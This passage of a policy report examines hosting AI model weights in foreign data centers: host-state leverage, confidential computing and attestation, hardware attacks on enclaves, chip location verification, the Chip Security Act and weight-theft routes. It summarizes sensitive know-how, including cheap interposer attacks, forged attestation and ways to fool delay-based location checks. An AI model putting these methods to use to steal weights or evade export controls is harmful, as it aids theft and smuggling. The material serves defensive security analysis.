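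BIS presents the change as recognition of the UAE's export controls and military partnership. It also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's role in the war with Iran. A country with less money and no military bases would probably not have obtained these terms.

The host's position improves further if American companies cannot build enough at home. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, written for the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. Marks says local resistance and slow grid connections are pushing American companies to consider moving some computing abroad, and that the Gulf states are presenting themselves as the solution.

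The leverage this gives the UAE depends on its share of a developer's capacity. OpenAI has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of computing with Nvidia and another 10 with the chip company Broadcom. Stargate UAE's gigawatt would be about a twentieth of that total, and losing it would be expensive but survivable. If OpenAI took all 5 gigawatts of the campus, the share would be a quarter, and an Emirati threat to cut the power would be far more serious.

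The two arguments are compatible, since each side can become more dependent on the other. For now the United States seems to have more leverage, because the UAE has no other source of equally good chips, while American companies can still build in Texas or Norway. However, Reuters reported in 2025 that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active in the UAE, and that investigators had tracked an organized ring smuggling AI chips to China from countries including the UAE.

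### The supplier's power to cut customers off

Customers also complain that an American supplier can still withdraw the service under these arrangements. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Two months later, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a Russian shareholder, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services.

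With closed models, both the cloud company and the developer can cut customers off. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned from its models, wherever the companies are based. Keeping the weights in the customer's country does not remove this power if the developer or its American partner still runs the machines. If an Emirati ministry used ChatGPT from a data center in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI could still end the service from California.

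The four arrangements offer different degrees of protection against this. A customer of Stargate UAE has the least protection, because OpenAI and Oracle run the service. Amazon's German staff could keep their region going without American help for some time, but if the parent company received an American order, that would depend on whether they were willing to defy their employer. S3NS could keep running the software it already has, but without security updates its cloud would become easier to attack every month.

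A disconnected installation would keep working the longest, since Google cannot turn it off remotely. The customer would still need replacement chips, and its model would gradually become outdated. How long it could use the model would also depend on the license, because Google could have written an expiry date into the contract or the software.

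## Proving what a distant machine is running

Contracts and ownership rules determine who may read a model's weights in a foreign data center. Confidential computing, which Google uses for its disconnected Gemini installations, is supposed to prevent the data center's operators from reading the weights, whatever the contract allows.

An ordinary server holds the decrypted weights in memory while it answers users. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who could read them there: whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), another customer on the same machine, or a person with physical access. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), judged them too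 immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

Confidential computing instead confines the decrypted weights to a protected area of the hardware, often called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never has, and it disables debugging tools that would reveal what is happening inside. A developer in California cannot see whether a server in Abu Dhabi is really in this mode, so the developer relies on attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its identity and software.

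### From an encrypted file to a running model

Systems differ in their details, but the release of a model to a distant server usually goes like this.

1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and ships only the encrypted file. A thief who copies it on the way gets something they cannot use. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the package at this stage as "inert".
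2. The server's processor contains a secret key that its manufacturer built into the hardware. The manufacturer also certifies the matching public key, so an ordinary computer, or a program imitating a protected one, cannot pass for the real thing.
3. As the server starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
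4. The developer's key server sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurement. An operator therefore cannot record a good report on Monday and present it again on Tuesday after changing the software.
5. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with a list of software that the developer has approved. Genuine hardware running the wrong program fails this check.
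6. Only then does the key server release the key to the weights. It encrypts that key so that only the enclave can read it, which is meant to stop anyone in between from collecting it.

The measurement can cover the whole startup sequence because the hardware chains the hashes together:

measurement after stage n = hash(measurement after stage n − 1, hash of the software for stage n)

If an operator adds one line to an early boot stage so that the server will write the weights to a disk, every later measurement changes. The final value is then not on the approved list, so the key server does not send the key. An operator therefore cannot get the key by restarting the machine with different software.

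*Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing a secret model without revealing it, follows much the same sequence. The enclave generates its own pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed report. The outside party checks that report before sending the encrypted model and its key. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave also hashes the weights when it starts, so a customer can compare the hash with the expected one to find out whether the operator has substituted a different model.

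A key server at home also gives the developer a way to withdraw. If the host state forbids the operator from deleting the weights, the developer can refuse to release the key at the next restart, leaving the operator with only an encrypted file. This doesn't help with machines that are still running, because they already have the key.

### Who still has to be trusted

Attestation reduces the number of parties a developer has to trust, but several remain, the most important being the chip maker. If it kept copies of the secret keys, or certified a false one, none of its chips' reports could be trusted. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, which is less of a concern for an American developer with weights in the Gulf than for a European ministry worried about American law.

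The developer also depends on the people who wrote the firmware, the low-level software inside the processor that does much of the measuring and guards the enclave. A mistake in the firmware can undermine everything that relies on it, including the report that is supposed to reveal the mistake.

Attestation also shows only which program is running, so if the developer approves an inference server with a careless logging feature, the chip will certify it even though it leaks data. The design in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* therefore keeps the trusted part small. A short "loader" program decrypts data, passes it to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference software, which engineers change often, runs outside the loader and never receives decrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after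 several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic is considering other functions for the loader, such as limiting how much data can leave, or running the model only after a safety filter has approved the request.

Whoever controls the key server decides which machines count as trustworthy. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. The AI company Cohere uses an Intel service to check the reports, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. The primer gives two processor types as examples for the service, and one is Intel's, so a customer may be relying on Intel both to make the processor and to check its reports. A disconnected installation cannot contact a key server in another country, so either some check has to take place on the customer's premises or the developer has to hand over the key in advance.

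### What today's chips support

An AI server has ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and both have to protect the weights. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect them on the processor by encrypting a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. Nvidia offers a confidential mode on its H100 and newer Blackwell chips. In the Intel and Nvidia combination that Asad and Grunseid tested, the hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips and among the AI chips. The developer checks two reports, one from Intel's hardware and one from Nvidia's, and the AI chip releases its working keys only after the checks succeed.

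Confidential mode is harder to use in large clusters. AI companies normally connect servers so that a chip in one can send data straight to the memory of a chip in another. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell servers they studied, so the data has to go through the ordinary processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. They expect a new standard for attaching devices to enclaves to remove this detour, but the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for their system in June 2026.

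A rough calculation shows which models this affects. Each Blackwell chip in the test had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight has almost 1.5 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fits, with some room left for users' conversations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at a few trillion parameters. A model with three trillion would have to be spread over several servers or have its parameters rounded to fewer bits.

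Anthropic's own design has a more basic gap. When Anthropic described the system, the features needed to share encrypted memory with an AI chip were not well established, so it said it would rely on its computing providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. That is reasonable with a trusted cloud company in Virginia, but it leaves out the protection a developer most needs when the operator is foreign and untrusted.

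### What it costs in speed

Four sets of measurements from 2025 and 2026 give quite different figures for the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested the older H100. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested Blackwell chips, and Nvidia tested its own Blackwell Ultra.

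| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, many requests at once | 11.5–20.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight Blackwell B200 chips | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% when not |
| Nvidia | Blackwell Ultra | 1–7.5% |

The lowest figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology, but Asad and Grunseid explain the spread convincingly. Arithmetic on the chips barely slows down. The slowdown comes when data or instructions cross an encrypted link, and each separate instruction to the AI chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled its instructions into one package, confidential mode made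 each step only 4 percent longer.

The loss also depends on the workload. On eight chips, with questions of about 1,000 tokens, it fell from 14 percent for 256-token answers to about 1 percent for 2,048-token answers, because most of the encrypted traffic between chips occurs while the model reads the question. Training on eight chips, where the chips exchange data constantly, ran 10 to 13 percent slower in the better configurations.

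A site with 1,000 chips does the work of 970 at a 3 percent loss and 800 at a 20 percent loss. Few developers would refuse to host abroad over the smaller loss, but the larger one is serious. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed for attestation and startup, or what happens when a model spans several servers, so the loss for the very largest models is still unclear.

### Where companies use it

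Most existing services use confidential computing to protect the user's data from the company that provides the model. The best known is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has made public for inspection. Meta has a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud offers a model inside an Intel-protected virtual machine, with a public policy listing the versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed to hide customers' questions and the model's answers from the operator of the machines.

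None of these systems was built mainly to keep weights from a foreign host, but the same enclave can protect both the weights and users' questions. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that AI companies have their own reason to want this, because a thief would have to break the protections around users' questions to get at the weights. However, a single flaw in the enclave could expose both.

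Google's on-premises Gemini is the clearest case of a closed model running with this protection in someone else's building. In 2026 Nvidia announced that Gemini models were in preview on its Blackwell chips in Google Distributed Cloud, the product line that includes the disconnected version. The companies mostly advertise the privacy of customers' questions and training data. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that model owners can protect their models against unauthorized access and tampering, which is presumably why Google was willing to ship the weights.

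Other labs have said less. Anthropic described its design as a sketch of early research and did not promise a product. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE does not indicate whether the Abu Dhabi site will use attestation and key release.

### Attacks by people with access to the server

In the autumn of 2025, two academic teams showed that cheap homemade devices placed inside a server could defeat these protections. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, its joint work with the University of Birmingham, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported on work from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Georgia Tech and Purdue team extended its attack to the current type within weeks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published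 in September 2026, presents another attack on current servers.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Access to the motherboard; under 50 euros |
| WireTap | Authenticity of reports from SGX, Intel's protection for single programs | Physical access; under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Authenticity of Intel's reports and of checks on Nvidia chips; secrecy on AMD servers | Physical access; under $1,000 |
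| DDRop | Authenticity of Intel TDX reports, and secrecy of memory in Intel's default mode | One short visit and control of the server's software; $159 in parts |

The low prices matter because earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. Skill is still a barrier, although the DDRop team has published its designs. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

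The chip makers replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) wrote of the first two attacks that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against tampering, when the attacker has physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice on the later attack, left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that no update can change the memory encryption of its current processors.

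Intel recommended a stronger memory protection mode on its newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would only limit DDRop. An attacker could no longer tamper with another customer's protected machine, but could still start their own machine with altered software and have it pass attestation as trusted.

The makers' defense is partly fair, since Intel published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, the hardware's security depends on the operator keeping the building secure, and many customers buy the hardware to avoid trusting the operator.

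Some recent attacks used only software and needed no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) broke AMD's SEV-SNP, letting an operator in control of the hypervisor read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret of an older generation of AMD server processors. Makers can fix some software flaws, and a key server can then refuse machines that lack the update. But if a chip's root secret has leaked, its signature no longer proves anything, including that the chip is up to date.

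A third kind of weakness is in the connection to the attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system for WhatsApp. A key server using the same kind of connection might check a genuine machine and then send the key to a compromised one.

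### When the host is the adversary

These failures matter little to a developer that runs its own guarded data center at home. An attacker would have to get past locks, cameras and staff checks to open a server unobserved, and confidential computing is an extra obstacle after those. In a rented building abroad, the guards may work for the party the developer fears. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might get the few minutes needed through a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, or access compelled by the authorities. The last two are particularly easy for a host state, which controls customs and the police. One such intrusion is enough, because the operator normally already has the encrypted weights and a leak cannot be undone.

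An attacker who can forge a report does not need to open the server that runs the model. Chuang and colleagues found that one stolen Intel key let them sign false reports on any computer. A thief could take such a key from a machine bought second-hand in another country, present the false report to the developer's key server and ask for the weights. They suggest that the key server accept only particular processors that the developer knows to be in secure places. This would stop the thief with the second-hand machine but not a host state, because the approved processors are in its territory.

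As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them, RAND's conditions for an enclave holding weights at SL4 or SL5 are that it should include protection against physical attacks, keep the key to the weights inside it, and run only audited and signed code. Intel and AMD say their server processors do not meet the condition on physical attacks.

A developer could make up for this with a locked room staffed by its own people, like the "vault within a vault" Microsoft considered for the UAE, and with cabinets that detect tampering and erase the keys. These measures would make a secret attack by a technician much harder. If police came with a court order, the developer's guards would probably have to let them in, and the weights would be safe only if the machines had erased their keys before anyone reached them.

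Confidential computing is still useful at a foreign site. It protects the weights if disks are stolen, makes it much harder for an administrator to copy them remotely, and forces a hostile operator to physically break into the hardware instead of running a few commands. A commercial host with a reputation to lose may well not take that risk, but a foreign intelligence service probably would if it wanted the model badly enough. For the most capable models, the choice of country and operator therefore remains at least as important as the choice of chip.

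## Checking where the hardware is

An attestation report identifies a chip and the software running on it, but not the country the chip is in. If someone moved a server from Abu Dhabi across a border, it would still produce equally valid reports. A developer or government that wants to know where the chip is needs a separate check, called location verification.

Most research on checking where chips are aims to help American officials find smuggled ones. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A developer with weights abroad could use the same methods to check where the hardware holding them is.

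### What a round trip shows

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. The signature and the random number serve the same purposes as in attestation.

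maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in ordinary optical fiber and about 300 in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers by fiber, or 150 kilometers by any means. The larger figure is the safe one, because an adversary could send the signal part of the way by radio or laser, which is faster than fiber. The round trip also includes the time the chip spends signing, which can only loosen the limit.

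If a landmark in Abu Dhabi receives a chip's reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 450 kilometers, or within 300 if the whole route is fiber. This rules out Europe and China, but not Qatar, Oman or the southern coast of Iran.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne work through an example with real network delays. A chip in Tokyo would answer a landmark server in Osaka in about 9.3 milliseconds. At the speed signals travel in fiber, the chip must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka, so it cannot be in China. If its owner had resold it to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take about 48 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 kilometers. Officials could no longer rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

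The example is less convincing with the safe figure, the speed of light in a vacuum. The Tokyo chip's limit rises to 1,400 kilometers, and Shanghai is roughly 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, so an honest owner would narrowly fail to show that the chip is not in Shanghai. IAPS expects that such failures could happen in more than half of cases at that speed.

### From one circle to an area

A reply to one landmark shows that the chip is inside a circle around that landmark, and replies to several landmarks show that it is where their circles overlap. If a chip is within 450 kilometers of each of two landmarks that are 800 kilometers apart, the overlap is a strip 100 kilometers wide and about 410 kilometers long. A third landmark beyond either end of the strip could shorten it.

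An unsigned design note with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to run such a network. The landmarks are known distances apart, so they first measure the delays among themselves to calculate a maximum distance for each delay, one that holds for about 95 percent of the measurements. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. The operators flag a chip only if suspicious results persist for hours or days. The note cites academic tests that located machines to within about 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

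Accuracy depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a limit of 79 kilometers for a rented chip in a region with many landmarks, and 298 kilometers for one whose nearest landmark was farther away.

An operator can make a chip look farther away, but not nearer, by delaying its replies. A 10-millisecond delay adds 1,500 kilometers to the circle's radius at the safe speed. A fast reply is therefore evidence that a chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far. So a regulator has to ask owners to show that their chips are in a permitted area, and treat slow replies as inconclusive. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, after which the chip has not been cleared.

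However, delays can mislead software that calculates a single most likely position. An operator who slows only the replies to eastern landmarks makes the chip appear farther west than it is. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers shifted the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers this way, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. The maximum-distance circles would still have contained the true position.

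Limits based on typical internet delays have a similar weakness. Suppose the limit assumes that traffic covers only 60 kilometers per millisecond of round trip, as ordinary traffic does. An operator with a private fiber line could answer a landmark from 600 kilometers away in 6 milliseconds, and the chip would appear to be within 360 kilometers. IAPS estimates that a leased line from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. This is a small expense for anyone with a large illicit cluster. A regulator can prevent this by basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, but then more chips at their reported locations will fail the check.

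### How an adversary can defeat the check

The most serious failure is a thief copying the chip's signing key, because the thief can then put a cheap decoy holding the key near the landmark and move the real chip anywhere. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the chip features that protect the key to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. The TEE.fail attack makes this concern realistic.

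Relaying messages can defeat the location check only if the check is carelessly designed. A relay that forwards the landmark's challenge to a distant chip and waits for the signature doesn't make the chip seem closer, because the signal still has to travel the whole distance. But AI chips usually cannot communicate with a landmark by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor does it for them. If the landmark times the processor's immediate reply and collects the AI chip's signature later, it has located only the processor. The timed reply must therefore contain the AI chip's signature.

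Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. In their test program, many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order they reach it in differs from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its results for many secret starting numbers. The landmark would later send one of those numbers and compare the chip's result with the recorded one, using each number only once so that a thief could not replay an old result.

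In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run and every time from two. The test was small, and it does not show whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same as the chip ages or its temperature changes. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, so an adversary who could make the program run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds. At the speed of light, that is enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometers. A much shorter program would make the method more useful.

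An adversary can also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent location by about 700 kilometers. Landmarks near a hostile state's border give the best measurements, but landmarks inside the state are the easiest for its agents to reach.

Network delays can make a chip's location hard to verify even when no one is trying to hide it. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Timing signals over such a route could not prove which continent a chip was on.

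Finally, some chips never reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the method cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not running. Someone who diverts a chip before its first installation can keep it off any network that leads to a landmark. A missing reply may prompt an investigation, but it does not reveal the chip's location.

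### Satellites, inspections and inventories

Satellite positioning is much more precise than signal delay, often to within a few meters, but data centers tend to block the signals. IAPS also cites researchers who built equipment to fake GPS for about $200. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that newer services, such as the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo system, may be harder to fake. A data center would still need an antenna with a view of the sky, and an operator who controls the antenna could place it elsewhere and relay the signals.

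Inspectors can be deceived even when they see the machines in person. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace machines already smuggled to China. According to the indictment, one of the men posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise that, when inspectors arrive, they check the company representatives' credentials against those the company submitted beforehand and test that the equipment works.

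Under one proposal, officials could also require an owner to ship a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard if the chip had been moved to another country. Data centers replace chips routinely. In one study of 1,056 older Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
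|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Roughly where a running chip is, as often as needed | Copied keys; chips that are off or offline | High |
| Visit to the site | Which machines are there on the day | Cost; replicas | High |
| Short-notice return of chips | That the sampled chips were close by | Needs a registry and trained embassy staff | High |
| Video inspection | What the camera sees | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
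| Export documents | Where the seller and shipper said the chips went | Forgery; later resale | Low |

Inventories are the cheapest of these checks and the easiest to falsify, because operators write the records themselves. In its 2025 license exception for chip manufacturing, BIS told exporters to keep counts of the chips entering and leaving each facility, updated at least every six months. Inspectors can compare these counts with the chips on site.

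The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, disagrees with some of these ratings. It also favors signal delay backed by physical inspections, but ranks both above video inspections and mailed-in chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. CSET expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, a more modest claim than proving where every chip is.

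### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only version of their proposal would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate up to $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They also report that a rudimentary prototype worked on Nvidia's H100 chips.

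The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. According to Legis1, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on advanced chips before export. An August draft amendment from the House Rules Committee (2025) set a one-year deadline instead and specified technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. Neither version requires the check to use signal delay.

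The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators were expected to add it to their annual defense policy bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, posted by Senator Banks's office, 2026). It was still under consideration for that bill on November 12 (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026), so it did not yet bind anyone.

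Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. Newsroom America reported that, according to Foster, they answered "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

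Nvidia's own software makes it hard to maintain that checking chip locations is infeasible. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers managing large numbers of chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's location technology uses communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs, and the newer Blackwell chips are due to get it first. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

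Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers allegedly moved in two years. The new requirement applies to one kind of customer, so it would not automatically cover a university or state laboratory that buys its own chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the company's wider compliance measures to matter most for partners that do business in places like Malaysia and Singapore. CSET would prefer a certified third party to run the landmarks, because a company checking its own customers has a conflict of interest.

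Nvidia's other objection was about trust, which it summed up as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters answer that the bill requires none of these. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause saying that the law does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). A location check only reports where a chip is, but a buyer might reasonably worry about what a later law or software update would add.

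Foreign governments share this concern. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator met with Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). A friendly host state could object too, since an American company or agency would learn where the state's data centers are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a less intrusive design, in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark without identifying itself and reports only that it is in an allowed area. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's measurement, and that trust depends on the hardware being well protected.

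Critics also doubt that location is the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is even stronger for American policy on weights, because the storage rule mostly tested where a company had its headquarters, and a location check cannot distinguish an Emirati company from a French one in the same building.

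### Tying the weights to a place

A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen can no longer respond to a landmark server in Singapore in under a millisecond, so a location check can detect the move. The same check would miss a theft of model weights, because a thief can send a copy to Shenzhen while the original and all the chips stay in Singapore. The site could then pass its location check every day for years after the theft.

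Location checks protect weights only if the weight file is useless anywhere else. A developer could do this by adding a location test to the key release described in the previous section.

1. When a server starts, the developer's key server checks its attestation reports as before, and also checks that its chips are on the list for that site.
2. Landmarks challenge the same chips and time their signed replies. These replies should be short, since every extra millisecond of work adds 150 kilometers to the safe limit.
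3. The key server releases the key only if the whole area in which the chips could be lies inside the approved zone.
4. The key expires after a set period, perhaps a day, and the approved software erases it unless the chips pass the checks again.

Engineers have begun to write technical formats for such a system. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft posted with the internet's main standards body, defines a "proof of residency" that ties a program to an approved machine and zone for a limited time. Krishnan's June version, *V-PEA* (2026), expires on December 15 unless it is renewed. Neither version is an adopted standard.

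Checking that chips are at one known site is easier than finding them anywhere in the world. A developer can put a landmark in a nearby building and expect a reply within, say, 0.2 milliseconds, which would mean the chips are no more than 30 kilometers from the landmark. For a data center in Abu Dhabi, this would rule out Iran, which a 3-millisecond reply could not. The developer would have to protect the landmark as carefully as the key server, because the host state could seize it and report false times.

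This arrangement also gives operators a reason to respond to landmarks. A smuggled chip that never responds can still run any software its owner has, but a server that never responds would not receive the key. The server's chips would still run other models, so the developer would not need the kill switch that Nvidia and its customers fear.

The location test adds little if someone has extracted a signing key, because a single decoy can then pass both checks by sending a forged report and a fast reply. The thief still has to place the decoy near the approved site, which is an obstacle for a criminal on another continent but hardly one for the host state's intelligence service.

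The design also doesn't fix the weaknesses of confidential computing. An operator inside the approved zone who defeats it can take the decrypted weights without moving a chip. A copy stolen earlier from the developer's offices would run on any suitable chips, including Chinese-made ones that have no connection to the landmarks.

Finally, the developer would have to accept that some checks would fail even though the machines had not moved. If a damaged cable sent traffic on a detour that added 10 milliseconds, the limit around the Abu Dhabi site would grow from 30 to about 1,500 kilometers, and the key server would refuse a machine that was still there. A developer could allow a grace period, but this would also give a thief more time. A disconnected installation, such as the one Google sells for Gemini, cannot contact an outside landmark, so its owner would have to rely on inspections to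 show that the machines are still in place.

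## Does location change the risk of theft?

A location check cannot detect a thief who copies the weights over the internet or takes them from the developer's own offices. The case for controlling where copies are hosted therefore depends on how much of the risk of theft comes from the hosting site.

### Six routes

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help a thief obtain them. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. For assessing the effect of location, the methods can be grouped into six routes.

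| Route | What the thief does | Does the place matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Exploits a software flaw over a network | Little |
| Stolen credentials | Tricks someone into revealing a password, or finds an exposed key | Little |
| Insiders | Bribes, threatens or plants an employee or contractor | Partly: local staff face local pressure, but the developer's engineers may have access from home |
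| Suppliers | Tampers with software or equipment the site uses | Partly: software is the same everywhere, but deliveries and repairs are local |
| Physical access | Opens a server, attaches a device or seizes the building | Strongly |
| Order from the host state | Compels the operator to hand over a copy | Almost entirely |

A hacker in another country can reach a server in Ireland as easily as one in Virginia if both run the same software and are equally well maintained. Physical access is different because someone has to be at the site, though the equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Thieves can also combine the two methods, for example by paying a cleaner to plug in the cable and doing the rest from abroad.

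A model in use is exposed to theft in several ways. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, considers three kinds of attacker: one who controls another customer's software or a neighboring machine, one who has taken over an AI chip on the same internal network, and one who can insert a device into the connection between the processor and the AI chips. In servers without confidential computing, the weights cross that connection unencrypted and in a regular pattern. Only the third attacker needs to enter the building, but a foreign operator that rents out its other machines also chooses who the neighbors are.

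RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights secretly. It warns that organizations will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power within their own borders. A security level that would keep Chinese hackers out of a site in Virginia may therefore be too low in a country whose own government is the likely thief.

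### What has leaked so far

There were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, RAND counted at least one leak of weights, and arguably two, that gave the public permanent access to one of the most capable models of its time.

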